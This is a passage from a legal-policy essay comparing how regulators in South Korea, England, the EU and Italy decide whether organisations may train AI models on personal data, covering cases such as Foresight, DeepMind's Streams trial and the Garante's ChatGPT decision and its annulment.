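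### An approval to train

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 20 August 2026. It takes effect on 9 March 2027 (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*), so as of early December 2026 no company has been able to use its permission to train. The Commission published a draft decree with the detailed rules on 23 November and will take comments until 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화*).

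BKL's *NATIONAL ASSEMBLY PASSES PIPA AMENDMENT* (2026), a Korean law firm's commentary, goes through the new Articles 28-12 to 28-15. An application would work like this:

1. The controller must already hold the data lawfully. The provisions cover using existing data beyond their original purpose to develop or improve AI. Collecting new data or giving data to another company needs a separate legal analysis.
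2. The controller shows that anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the development difficult, and that it has adequate safeguards. It must also show that the project serves the public interest, protects the people concerned or others, or brings a social benefit, with a manifestly low risk of unjustified harm to anyone's interests.
3. For riskier projects, such as some that use sensitive data, the controller analyses the risks and submits the results before the decision.
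4. The Commission decides whether the project meets the requirements and may attach conditions. It also decides, case by case, which other protections in the Act to lift, such as the limits on sensitive data or the duty to tell people where the controller obtained their data.
5. The controller adds the use to its privacy policy. The Commission publishes the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of the risk assessment.
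6. The controller must start within six months unless it has a good reason for delay, and the Commission checks on it periodically. The Commission must stop the processing if, for example, the applicant gave false information or no longer meets a requirement or condition.

박 adds that the draft decree would require the controller to name a responsible person and destroy the data once it no longer needs them. The Commission can shorten the procedure for technology substantially the same as something it has already reviewed, which will help companies that retrain their models often.

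BKL says that a controller must meet all the requirements, but the Commission's own account differs. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an unofficial translation of its announcement, joins the difficulty of using pseudonymised data and the public interest with "or", which suggests that either is enough. BKL's reading is more reliable because it follows the articles one by one. If either were enough, a company could use identifiable records for a public-interest project even if pseudonymised ones would serve just as well.

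The first requirement is easiest to meet with video. *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과* (방, 2026) explains that self-driving software has to learn from posture, small movements and the positions of people and vehicles. Footage therefore loses much of its value when developers alter the people in it. The case is weaker for chat messages, because although wording and context matter for training a chatbot, Scatter Lab could have deleted phone numbers and addresses without spoiling its data. It would also have struggled to show that a companion chatbot built from intimate conversations brought a social benefit at manifestly low risk, so Iruda would probably not have been approved.

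Even an approval would not have covered the reply database. The amendment allows reuse for "AI technology development", and sending a woman's old message to a stranger is part of operating the chatbot. A company with approval to train will still need a legal basis for the personal data its finished system handles. The Commission seems to be working on this separately. Digital Today reports that the Commission's 2026 expert body is shifting its focus from data collection and training to risks that arise while services run.

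Permission to train and permission to deploy are still connected, because the Commission cannot judge a project's social benefit without considering what the model is for. The amendment also lets the Commission consider people whom a developer could not realistically ask for consent. The Commission must consider harm to third parties, including the other person in a chat, who never accepted any terms.

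### Who decides for the people in the files

In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, the privacy lawyer Min objects that the amendment leaves the decision to the regulator when it could have set enforceable limits for controllers, and asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" The objection has force, because the Commission drafted the detailed rules and will decide the applications, choose which protections to lift and monitor the results. The Commission also has a stake in the scheme's success, since its chair, Song Kyung Hee, has described the amendment as a framework for "unlocking the potential of personal information use".

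A Korean applicant, unlike the Danish student aid agency, cannot write the terms for its own use of the data. But South Korea is worse than Denmark at notifying people individually. Koreans whose records go into an approved project may learn of it only from a privacy policy or the notice the Commission publishes after its decision. By then it is too late to give the Commission their views.

The amendment is also unclear about what happens to a trained model when an approval fails. The Commission must stop the processing of personal data, but BKL's commentary mentions no duty to destroy the model. PIPC (2025) reports that the Commission has ordered this before, when it told the payment company Alipay to destroy a model for scoring customers' risk of insufficient funds because Alipay had built it on data provided without users' consent. Such an order may be harder to justify against a company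 that had permission when it trained the model and later lost that permission.

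## Patient records: English hospital data and the European permit system

South Korea will soon have a regulator decide, project by project, who may develop AI with existing records. The European Union has adopted a similar system for health data, which starts in 2029. Two English cases show what can go wrong when no such body decides in advance. In both, an organisation that held patients' records assumed its existing permission covered a new technical use.

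### The Royal Free and a kidney alert

In 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust in London, began giving DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when blood results suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to the results, so no model learned from the records. The dispute was about testing, which is part of the development phase, as training is.

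Hospital staff in England can share a patient's records with colleagues for "direct care" without asking permission each time. They rely on implied consent, because someone who comes for treatment expects the people treating them to see their records. The Trust argued that its arrangement with DeepMind was direct care, since Streams would help clinicians treat patients.

The Information Commissioner disagreed. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the Trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, the British law that preceded the GDPR, and had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in a test. A safety test checks whether an app is fit for use in care and does not treat the patients whose records it uses. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* explains that the ICO was concerned that a third party had received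 the records to test a new mobile application.

The ICO also found that the Trust had not shown why a test needed 1.6 million records. Patients did not know about the processing, so they could not use their legal right to stop it. The agreement with DeepMind also did too little to limit the data and the purpose. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports breaches of at least four of the Act's principles.

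Hospitals have a duty to test software before they rely on it, and testing on artificial records may miss faults that real ones reveal. But this does not settle how many records the Trust could use or whether it had to tell anyone. The ICO did not rule out such trials or fine the Trust, but asked it to sign an undertaking. Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* lists the undertaking's four parts: a proper legal basis for this project and any future trial, an account of how the Trust would respect its duty of confidence, a privacy impact assessment, and an audit.

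The audit proposed to judge confidentiality by the clinician's conscience. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) calls this inconsistent with current thinking, which starts from the patient's expectations, though the ICO acknowledged that the common law of confidence lies outside its powers. Few clinicians would feel guilty about helping to build a better kidney alert, so a test of conscience would let almost any well-meant AI development project count as care.

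Digi's test database fared better in court, but Digi had kept the data in its own hands.

### A model trained on the records of 57 million people

Foresight is much larger, and it did involve training. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it to predict medical events roughly as ChatGPT predicts words. They turned each patient's coded record into a sequence that starts with a few fixed facts and then lists diagnoses, procedures and medications in order, with markers for the passage of time. The model learned to predict the next item. To estimate a risk, it continues one patient's sequence many times. If 12 of 100 continuations contain a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12%.

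Ellershaw (2025), one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Foresight* that the team trained a model with 243 million parameters on eight linked datasets covering 57 million people and about 8 billion events. Training took four days on eight graphics processors. The team planned to test how well the model predicted about 1,500 diseases over one year and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection, and to compare the results by age, sex and ethnicity and with those of a much simpler statistical model. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* instead reports over 10 billion events, in records from November 2018 to December 2023.

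All of this took place inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. The trained model stayed there too. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

The records no longer carried names or NHS numbers, but a single code linked all of a person's events. The campaign group medConfidential, which briefed the regulator against the project and its organiser, Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times (*Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, 2025). Her combination of dates is almost certainly unique, and anyone who recognised it could read the rest of her history. The records were therefore still personal data, although a minister called them "anonymised" when HDR UK announced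 the project.

### Whether the COVID-19 permission covered the training

During the pandemic the government required GP practices to supply coded records to the NHS for COVID-19 purposes only. Researchers could use them through a consortium led by HDR UK, a charity that serves as the national institute for health data science. Foresight was one project under the consortium's wider COVID-19 permission.

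The case for the project is that it set out to predict the direct and indirect outcomes of COVID-19. The pandemic delayed operations, screening and diagnoses, so its indirect outcomes affect most areas of medicine. But this reasoning would allow almost any study of English health after 2020. Ellershaw's slides also list two broader aims: to show that the NHS can train AI models at scale, and to stimulate debate about using its data to improve all patient care. The entry in HDR UK's register mentions simulated clinical trials and the government's ambition to build "UK Sovereign foundation models".

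The ICO investigated, but its report does not seem to be public. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, largely because NHS England had taken HDR UK's word for it. medConfidential says the complaint against HDR UK failed because the ICO held that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, though the ICO also found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. This account comes from an opponent of the project, but one that reports a partial defeat on the legal question.

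### Who was asked

The GPs' joint IT committee, which represents the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners, complained instead that nobody had told it about the training, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. On 29 May 2025 the committee emailed NHS England, recommending that NHS England refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in a statement (RCGP 2025) that GPs wanted to be sure "data isn't being used beyond its scope".

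The committee had reason to expect to be consulted because, under NHS England's published procedure, a professional advisory group with members from both bodies reviews any application that includes GP data. According to medConfidential's complaint, the group discussed the consortium's general COVID-19 application in 2020 and 2021 but never reviewed Foresight, which began in 2023. HDR UK's own approvals board handled new projects instead.

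According to the project's announcement, members of the public helped review and approve it, but the 57 million patients had less say. NHS England promised in its *Transparency notice GPES data for pandemic planning and research (COVID-19)* to respect objections that people had registered with their GP practice. The separate national opt-out from research use did not apply to pandemic work, so the training set could have included patients who had used only that opt-out.

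The two questions are independent. Even if the COVID-19 permission covered Foresight, NHS England left out a group it had said it would consult. And the GPs' committee could not have widened the permission by approving the model, because the government had limited that permission to COVID-19.

### After the pause

NHS England suspended Foresight in June 2025. It also stopped HDR UK from approving projects itself and sent the pending ones to its Advisory Group for Data, which gives independent advice on access. According to medConfidential, the group did not support most of them at first. Eight projects later passed after their teams rewrote the applications, with a warning that any published results must flow from COVID-19 purposes.

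Foresight was still paused in late 2026. Its researchers published a preprint in August, which medConfidential quotes. When NHS England stopped their access, they had trained several versions of the model and measured the accuracy of its predictions, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential says nobody has submitted the project for approval since. The public therefore has a description of the model but no results cleared by NHS England's disclosure checkers.

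In February 2026 the government issued directions that let NHS England share GP data from its pandemic collection for research beyond COVID-19. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes this as a new purpose for data it already collects. Participants in an approved study, or someone acting for them, must have given explicit consent to that study. The change doesn't help Foresight, because its patients never gave consent.

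Doctors' representatives objected even to this narrower step, warning in Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) that reusing the dataset without asking patients could damage trust. The health department answered that it would share data only with explicit consent. Both sides have a point, because a volunteer who agreed years ago to let a study see their medical records has consented to the research, but the government told the same person in 2020 that this dataset was for COVID-19.

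### How a European data permit works

The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, does not bind the United Kingdom, but under it a public body would have considered the question raised by Foresight before training began. The Regulation separates primary use of health data, for a patient's own care, from secondary use, which covers research, policy-making, statistics and other purposes. Secondary use requires a permit from a Health Data Access Body, an authority that each member state must set up.

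A company that wants to train a model to predict kidney failure from hospital records can apply for a permit under the European Health Data Space Regulation. Any person or organisation may apply, so commercial developers and universities do so on the same terms, although the Regulation reserves some purposes, such as official statistics, for public bodies. The company describes its project, the data it needs and its safeguards. If the records are held in several countries, it files one application, and the access body in each country decides on the data held there. Once a body issues a permit, the hospitals must supply the records.

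A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* explains that the permitted purposes include scientific research, which covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, also those in medical devices. The research must aim to benefit end-users such as patients and health professionals, a condition that Mondaq's *The European Health Data Space Regulation* also stresses. The hospital hands over the records under a legal duty, so the release does not depend on the compatible-use test and the company does not have to argue that training is close to care. The company still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

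TEHDAS2's *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026) describes how access bodies should assess an application. It is non-binding advice from an EU-funded group of national health agencies. The access bodies confirm that the purpose is on the permitted list, look for signs of a prohibited use, and decide what protection any trade secrets or intellectual property in the data need. They must also check that the applicant asks for no more data than the project requires. Anonymised data are the default, and an applicant who wants pseudonymised records has to explain why anonymised ones would not be enough.

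The permit lasts for at most ten years and can be extended once. The company works in a secure processing environment, much like the one that held Foresight, and may not try to identify anyone. It may take out only non-personal data, so it can remove the trained model only if such a model counts as anonymous, which is disputed. It must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

Some uses are forbidden whatever the applicant's reasons. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm people on the basis of their health records, or to refuse them a job, insurance or credit or offer them worse terms. Nor may anyone use it for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. These bans make permission to train depend on the intended deployment. An insurer could not get a permit to train a model for setting premiums, even though training algorithms is a listed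 purpose. It is less clear how far the ban would apply to an insurer that later bought a model someone else had trained for a legitimate purpose.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. Member states may allow exceptions for certain important public purposes. The opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards, so work under an earlier permit can continue. If someone hears about the kidney model in the news and opts out the next day, their records may therefore stay in its training data for years. The access bodies publish the permits they issue, which helps people who check.

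The Regulation entered into force in March 2025 and begins to apply in March 2027, but its permit rules do not start until 26 March 2029. The permit rules for genetic and some other data start two years after that. Cuatrecasas' *European Health Data Space Regulation* describes phases that run until 2034.

Under these rules, Foresight's team would not have needed to present the project as COVID-19 research. It could have said openly that it wanted to predict 1,500 diseases, and someone outside its consortium would have decided whether to allow it. Patients who had opted out before the decision would have been excluded. But the GPs' committee would have had no veto, and nobody would have asked the remaining patients for consent. A permit makes clear who decided and on what terms, but it does not show that the patients agreed.

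### Permission to use the tool on a patient

The kidney company's permit gives it no right to use the model in a hospital. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software intended to diagnose or predict disease is a medical device. Most such software must pass an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to certify devices. The manufacturer must produce clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended.

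The access body protects the people whose records are used for training, while the device assessment protects the patients the model is later used on. The kidney company might train its model properly under a permit, yet the model might predict badly in hospitals that record blood tests differently. A company that trained only on American records would need no European permit, but it would still need its device certified before selling it in Europe. Foresight's preprint makes the same distinction, saying that the model needs evaluation in real clinical settings "to generate evidence for regulatory approval".

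Britain also handles access to patient data and the regulation of healthcare AI separately. The February 2026 Directions changed who may see GP data. In October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

### What permits cost, and what defenders reply

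An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and may extend that by three more. The hospitals then have up to three months to deliver the data, and the access body normally has another two to make them available. Even without an extension, the kidney company could wait eight months to start training, whereas Foresight's training run took four days.

Narrow permissions also waste data. OpenSAFELY, a platform developed at the University of Oxford for analysing GP records, was limited to COVID-19 research for years. Its oversight board's notes from June 2025 record a fall in publications because interest in COVID-19 research was fading, and a strong wish for NHS England to finish the work on wider permissions (OpenSAFELY, 2025). Cathie Sudlow, who according to the preprint coordinated Foresight's approvals, calls the wider use of health data a huge opportunity in her review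 *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024). She told a parliamentary committee that emergency access had produced clear benefits during the pandemic, and that similar access could do as much or more for heart disease, cancer and dementia.

Requiring consent can also make the training data less representative. Foresight's developers wanted the whole population because smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases. Research volunteers tend to be healthier and better off than average, so a model trained only on them could serve other patients less well. This is a good reason to prefer a permit with an opt-out over individual consent, but it does not justify training without a permit.

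Defenders of the rules reply that researchers have the data only because patients and doctors trust the system. medConfidential points out that a 2021 scheme to collect GP records for planning and research collapsed within weeks of its launch. The group also argues that strict rules still allow useful work, because researchers can build and test a model inside the secure environment and then take out what they learned, such as which patients respond to a drug, instead of a large file that might contain patient data.

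Foresight's long pause is weak evidence that review takes too long, because its team has not applied for review. An application might have been refused, since the data were still limited to COVID-19 research. OpenSAFELY took the slower route, and the government has now directed GP practices to make data available through it for research on other diseases. According to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*, the BMA said that its joint GP IT committee, which had asked NHS England to pause Foresight, fully supported this.

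## ChatGPT and scraped web data: how regulators divided the process into stages

Foresight's team used records held by a public body that could cut off access to them. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, trained its models mostly on text from the public web, where no institution decides who may reuse what people write or what others write about them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and European regulators had to work out afterwards which parts of this work needed a justification and from what date.

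### The restriction of March 2023

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to intervene. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card numbers of paying subscribers. The Garante opened an investigation that soon went beyond the bug, and on 30 March its president temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy.

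The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which ended the investigation, lists four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not properly informed users or the other people whose data it collected. The authority saw no legal basis for using those data to train the models. ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and nothing prevented children under 13 from signing up. The second ground concerned training and the last two concerned the running service, but the order restricted everything at once.

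On 11 April the Garante suspended the restriction on nine conditions, and here it began to separate the two. Five of the conditions dealt mainly with training. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice telling users and non-users how it collected and used their data for training;
- give non-users an online tool for objecting to the use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests;
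- give users a tool for objecting too, if it chose legitimate interests;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance, to tell people that it had probably collected their data for training.

The other four requirements dealt with the service. OpenAI had to show people the notice before they registered, let them have false statements about themselves corrected or erased, ask users their age, and submit a plan for verifying it.

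The condition about the contract separates training from use most clearly. OpenAI has to process a ChatGPT user's message to answer it, but it can answer without training its next model on the message. On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the conditions due by the end of the month and had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis for training. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the models it had already built.

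### A legal basis before the launch

The final decision, no. 755 of 2 November 2024, distinguishes between processing the data that people supply when they register and chat, and training, which also uses online data about people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first round of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large, freely available archive of web pages. It said it filtered out websites that mainly collect personal details but could not exclude personal information altogether, because a model needs some of it to learn how language works.

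The main dispute was over when OpenAI had to justify the training. OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply to it before the launch, because it had no office in the EU, offered nothing to people there and did not monitor them. It had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. It argued that it had to identify a legal basis only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service.

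The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, held that OpenAI needed an identified legal basis by 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. The GDPR covers a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, even if the company does not foresee how many people will accept. ChatGPT was free, online, easy to use and available in Italy from the first day. OpenAI's documents showed that it started work on the assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not demonstrate that it had chosen a basis in time. This breached Article 6 and the accountability principle in Article 5(2), which requires a controller to be able to prove that it complies.

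The Garante's finding concerned timing and proof. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and left that question to the Irish regulator.

The reasoning also has a weakness. OpenAI scraped the web and trained its early models before the launch, when, by the authority's own account of its jurisdiction, the GDPR did not yet apply to the company. Yet the decision treats the launch as the start of the processing. OpenAI did later fine-tune its models on users' conversations, but it is hard to see how its earlier scraping could have breached European law before that law covered it. The finding makes more sense as a rule about release, under which a company that offers a model in Europe must be ready on that day to say on what basis it uses people's data for training. On this reading, deploying a model in Europe allows the regulator to examine its training, even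 if the training happened elsewhere.

The Garante also found that OpenAI had not adequately informed people. Its privacy policy, available only in English, did not inform non-users about training. The policy told users that OpenAI might use their data to improve its services, but the authority thought few people would connect this with training a generative model. Scatter Lab's clause about "New Service Development" failed in South Korea for much the same reason. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications about its work. The authority replied that it saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them, especially people who did not use ChatGPT.

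The fine was €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante set €9 million for the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks together, so the amount for the missing legal basis alone is unknown. Another €320,000 was for not reporting the March bug to the Italian authority. The remaining €5.68 million was for the information campaign, because OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements in two newspapers without agreeing the content beforehand. The authority ordered a new six-month campaign. It counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but considered that the training might have affected the whole population.

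### The wrong regulator

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled it on the first ground, that the Italian authority had no competence to issue it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", when a company's processing affects people across borders, the regulator in the member state where it has its main or only EU establishment is the lead authority. That regulator runs the case, and the others take part. A company without any EU establishment has no lead authority, and each national regulator can act on its own territory. OpenAI was in that position when the Garante opened sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in the EU.

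The Garante had tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the violations it regarded as continuing and kept those it regarded as complete before 15 February 2024, such as the failure to identify a legal basis by the launch. The Tribunale di Roma held that the law contains no such division. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB advised that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its establishment before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the EDPB had said its opinion concerned "mainly" continuing violations. The judge took the word to mean only that such cases are the most common.

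The Tribunale di Roma also reasoned that if competence depended on the type of violation, a judge would have to examine the merits to find out whether the regulator was entitled to examine them. Different authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. The GDPR lets regulators other than the lead authority act in purely local cases, in urgent ones, or when the lead authority declines a case, but the court found that none of these exceptions applied.

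Because the court upheld the first ground, it did not rule on the other nine. These included whether the GDPR applied from the day of the launch and whether OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training. The Garante's finding therefore has no legal force, although no court has rejected its reasoning.

The Garante sent Ireland's Data Protection Commission its papers on two open questions: whether legitimate interests can justify training on the data of users and non-users, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the principle of accuracy. Other national regulators also handed over their files on OpenAI, according to the Tribunale di Roma. The Irish regulator does not appear to have published a decision on any of these matters. More than three and a half years after the first restriction, there seems to be no European ruling in force on whether OpenAI was entitled to train the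 models behind ChatGPT. The one-stop shop prevents contradictory decisions, but here it also let a company move a nearly finished case to another country by opening a subsidiary.

### Five stages in the taskforce's report

Before OpenAI had a European base, the national regulators coordinated their investigations through a ChatGPT taskforce, which the EDPB created on 13 April 2023. Its report of May 2024 is a set of preliminary views, since the investigations were still running. The taskforce divided the processing into five stages:

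1. collecting training data, by scraping the web or reusing existing datasets;
2. pre-processing the data, including filtering;
3. training;
4. users' prompts and ChatGPT's output;
5. training ChatGPT on the prompts.

The taskforce divided the process this way because a justification for one stage may not fit another. It saw particular risks in the first three stages, because scraping collects details of people's lives from many sites without their involvement. In the last two, the company deals directly with users and can tell them clearly that it may train on what they type.

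A person's data can pass through all five stages even if they never use ChatGPT. For example, a scraper copies a woman's blog post about her divorce, and the post passes the filter and becomes training text. Years later her former husband describes her in a prompt while asking ChatGPT for advice, and OpenAI trains on the conversation. He could have read a notice and objected, but she has no account and would not know there was anything to object to. At the fifth stage she is in the same position as the other party in the KakaoTalk chats, so telling users about training on prompts solves only part of the problem.

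The stages also call for different standards. According to the Garante, the taskforce noted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but that people are likely to take the output as fact. A false sentence about someone is one of billions of examples during training, but it can harm that person if ChatGPT repeats it to their employer. The taskforce thought that OpenAI should warn users that the output may be inaccurate, but that a warning did not release it from the principle of accuracy.

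### Where the British and French regulators part

A stage is a step in processing data, a purpose is the reason for the processing, and several stages can share one purpose. The ICO treats scraping, development and application as three purposes, while CNIL can accept a single purpose if the developer knows the later use from the start.

Suppose a company scrapes hotel reviews to train a model that recognises fake ones, and plans to sell only that model. CNIL would accept a single purpose, because detecting fake reviews is legitimate and so building a detector is too. The ICO would want the company to state separate purposes for collecting the reviews, developing the model and deploying the finished tool. If the plan never changes, the main difference is how much the company has to write down.

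The difference matters more if the plan changes. A year later, the company discovers that its model can also estimate reviewers' incomes, and wants to sell the estimates to advertisers. Under the French approach, the training was legitimate because it was linked to detecting fake reviews, so the company would have to reassess whether it may use the reviews for advertising. Under the British approach, development had its own purpose, so the company would have to justify the new application but could more easily argue that the original training was still justified.

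The French approach therefore protects reviewers better against a change of plan. The British approach makes it harder to excuse careless scraping by pointing to a useful product, although CNIL also guards against this by assessing each phase separately.

For ChatGPT, the two approaches give nearly the same result. OpenAI said it had not foreseen a major consumer service, and nobody could have listed everything people would use it for. Such a developer cannot use CNIL's single purpose and must describe the type of model and the capabilities it can foresee. It is therefore for general-purpose models that regulators agree most that training needs its own purpose.

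### The draft guidelines on scraping

The taskforce dealt with one company, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in draft on 7 July 2026, cover any private organisation that scrapes the web to train or fine-tune generative AI, pays someone else to do it, or reuses a dataset that others have scraped. A developer that hires a scraper and gives it instructions is the controller for the scraping. If a developer takes over an existing dataset, the developer and the original scraper are normally each responsible for their own part.

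The draft adds little about purpose beyond repeating the rule and referring readers to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. For a general-purpose model whose use is undecided, the opinion recommends that developers state the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific, and internal or external. The EDPB gives this advice as part of the legitimate interests test. As a description of purpose, such a statement would be much vaguer than what CNIL asks for, because "commercial and external" fits almost every model on the market.

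The EDPB advises that, before collecting anything, a developer should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria, and leave out data it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations. It should also skip sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, or a CAPTCHA, a test that only a human is meant to pass. During and after collection, the EDPB wants filters that recognise data by their format, such as telephone numbers, and anonymisation or pseudonymisation where feasible.

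Developers must also tell people what they are doing, but not always one by one. A detailed public notice can be enough for a dataset that covers millions of people and goes back 20 years, if the developer takes other protective measures. A developer that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses are in the data has to write to them. The Danish student aid agency also had to write to people, because it could identify its applicants, who numbered about 3,000.

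The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work as a legal basis for scraping, because a scraper has no relationship with the people concerned. Nor can the scraper infer consent from the fact that someone posted publicly or that a site has no robots.txt file. Legitimate interests remains the likely basis, and several of the draft's examples show how it would apply:

- On a freely accessible platform that allows scraping and tells its users so, people can reasonably expect others to train AI models on their posts.
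- They cannot expect it on a platform that blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow such training.
- A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting malicious reuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests.
- A text model may generally pass if its developer uses only openly accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation, restricts problematic output, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights.

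The last example is much narrower than a crawl of the whole web. Much of what the web contains about a person comes from others, such as a local newspaper or a former colleague. A developer could meet the condition for selected blogs, but hardly for an archive like Common Crawl.

If the balancing test goes against a developer, it can add safeguards, such as a right to object before collection starts or a list where people can register their accounts for exclusion. The EDPB says these safeguards must go beyond what the law already requires. But it lists excluding certain sources as one of them, and also describes that exclusion as important for complying with the duty to collect no more data than necessary. A measure the developer has to take anyway could therefore count in its favor in the balancing test.

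### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Any large scrape will contain posts about illness, faith or sexuality. A strict reading of the CJEU's 2023 ruling on mixed datasets would therefore bring most web scraping for AI under the prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR, even if the developer is careful.

The EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines, for a solution. The CJEU accepted that a search engine cannot check every page on the web in advance. The prohibition on processing sensitive personal data therefore binds its operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result about them. A court in Cologne had already used the judgment in 2025 in a case about Meta's AI training.

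The EDPB would let a developer rely on the same reasoning only case by case, and on four conditions:

- the processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- the sensitive data are incidental and residual, meaning that the developer did not want them and tried to avoid them;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the scrape will include them;
- the developer does what is within its power to keep them from spreading.

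The last condition requires work at every stage. The developer filters out sensitive data before collection and deletes any it finds afterwards, including data that someone plausibly reports. During development, it tests whether anyone can extract such data from the model. After deployment, whoever uses the model must monitor its output and block any sensitive data that appear. Permission to train on these terms lasts only as long as this monitoring continues.

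The comparison with search engines is weakest on deletion, which matters most to the person concerned. A search engine can remove a link from its results on request, but the EDPB acknowledges that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It therefore accepts output filters for now and expects developers to consider "unlearning", techniques for removing particular data from a model, as these improve. A filter may stop the model from repeating someone's diagnosis, but the diagnosis stays in the model. The draft also leaves open which features of AI training resemble a search engine closely enough to meet the first condition.

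### Objections to the draft

The EDPB took comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026. Critics on both sides attacked the draft, and some thought it inconsistent.

privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's admissions that a controller may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model forget it. Its complaint is that the requirements do not always change accordingly. The draft bears this out. The EDPB writes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can demonstrate compliance for a dataset whose contents it cannot fully know, and then states that the developer must do so nonetheless. A careful company learns from this that it carries the risk, but not how to reduce it.

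The scraping industry objects to the weight the guidelines give to robots.txt. In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the legal chief of Zyte, which sells scraping tools, argues that a 30-year-old technical standard should not become a legal barrier, and that making it one would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an obvious commercial interest, but it is right that the file records the wishes of whoever runs the site. People who post on a forum may feel differently, and they usually cannot edit the file. The worry about monopolies also has some basis, because the guidelines do not cover an organisation's use of its own data. A large platform could block scrapers and still train on its users' posts, subject to the general rules of the GDPR.

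The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wants the EDPB to state that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful. It also criticises the draft for leaving out data brokers that scrape the web and offer the results to others without intending to train AI themselves. The advice on what to do before scraping would therefore not reach them.

This gap could be large. A developer that uses a broker's dataset must still find a legal basis and filter what it receives, but by then someone has already copied the data without applying the recommended criteria. Common Crawl, which OpenAI says was the main source for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, seems to fit the description of an organisation that collects pages and makes them available to others. If so, the guidelines would not have applied to the original collection of most of ChatGPT's training text.

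## A model trained unlawfully: may it still be used?

By the time a regulator looks into a company's training data, the company has usually finished the model and put it to use, as OpenAI had. On 4 September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB whether a developer's unlawful use of personal data to build a model also makes it unlawful to keep using the model.

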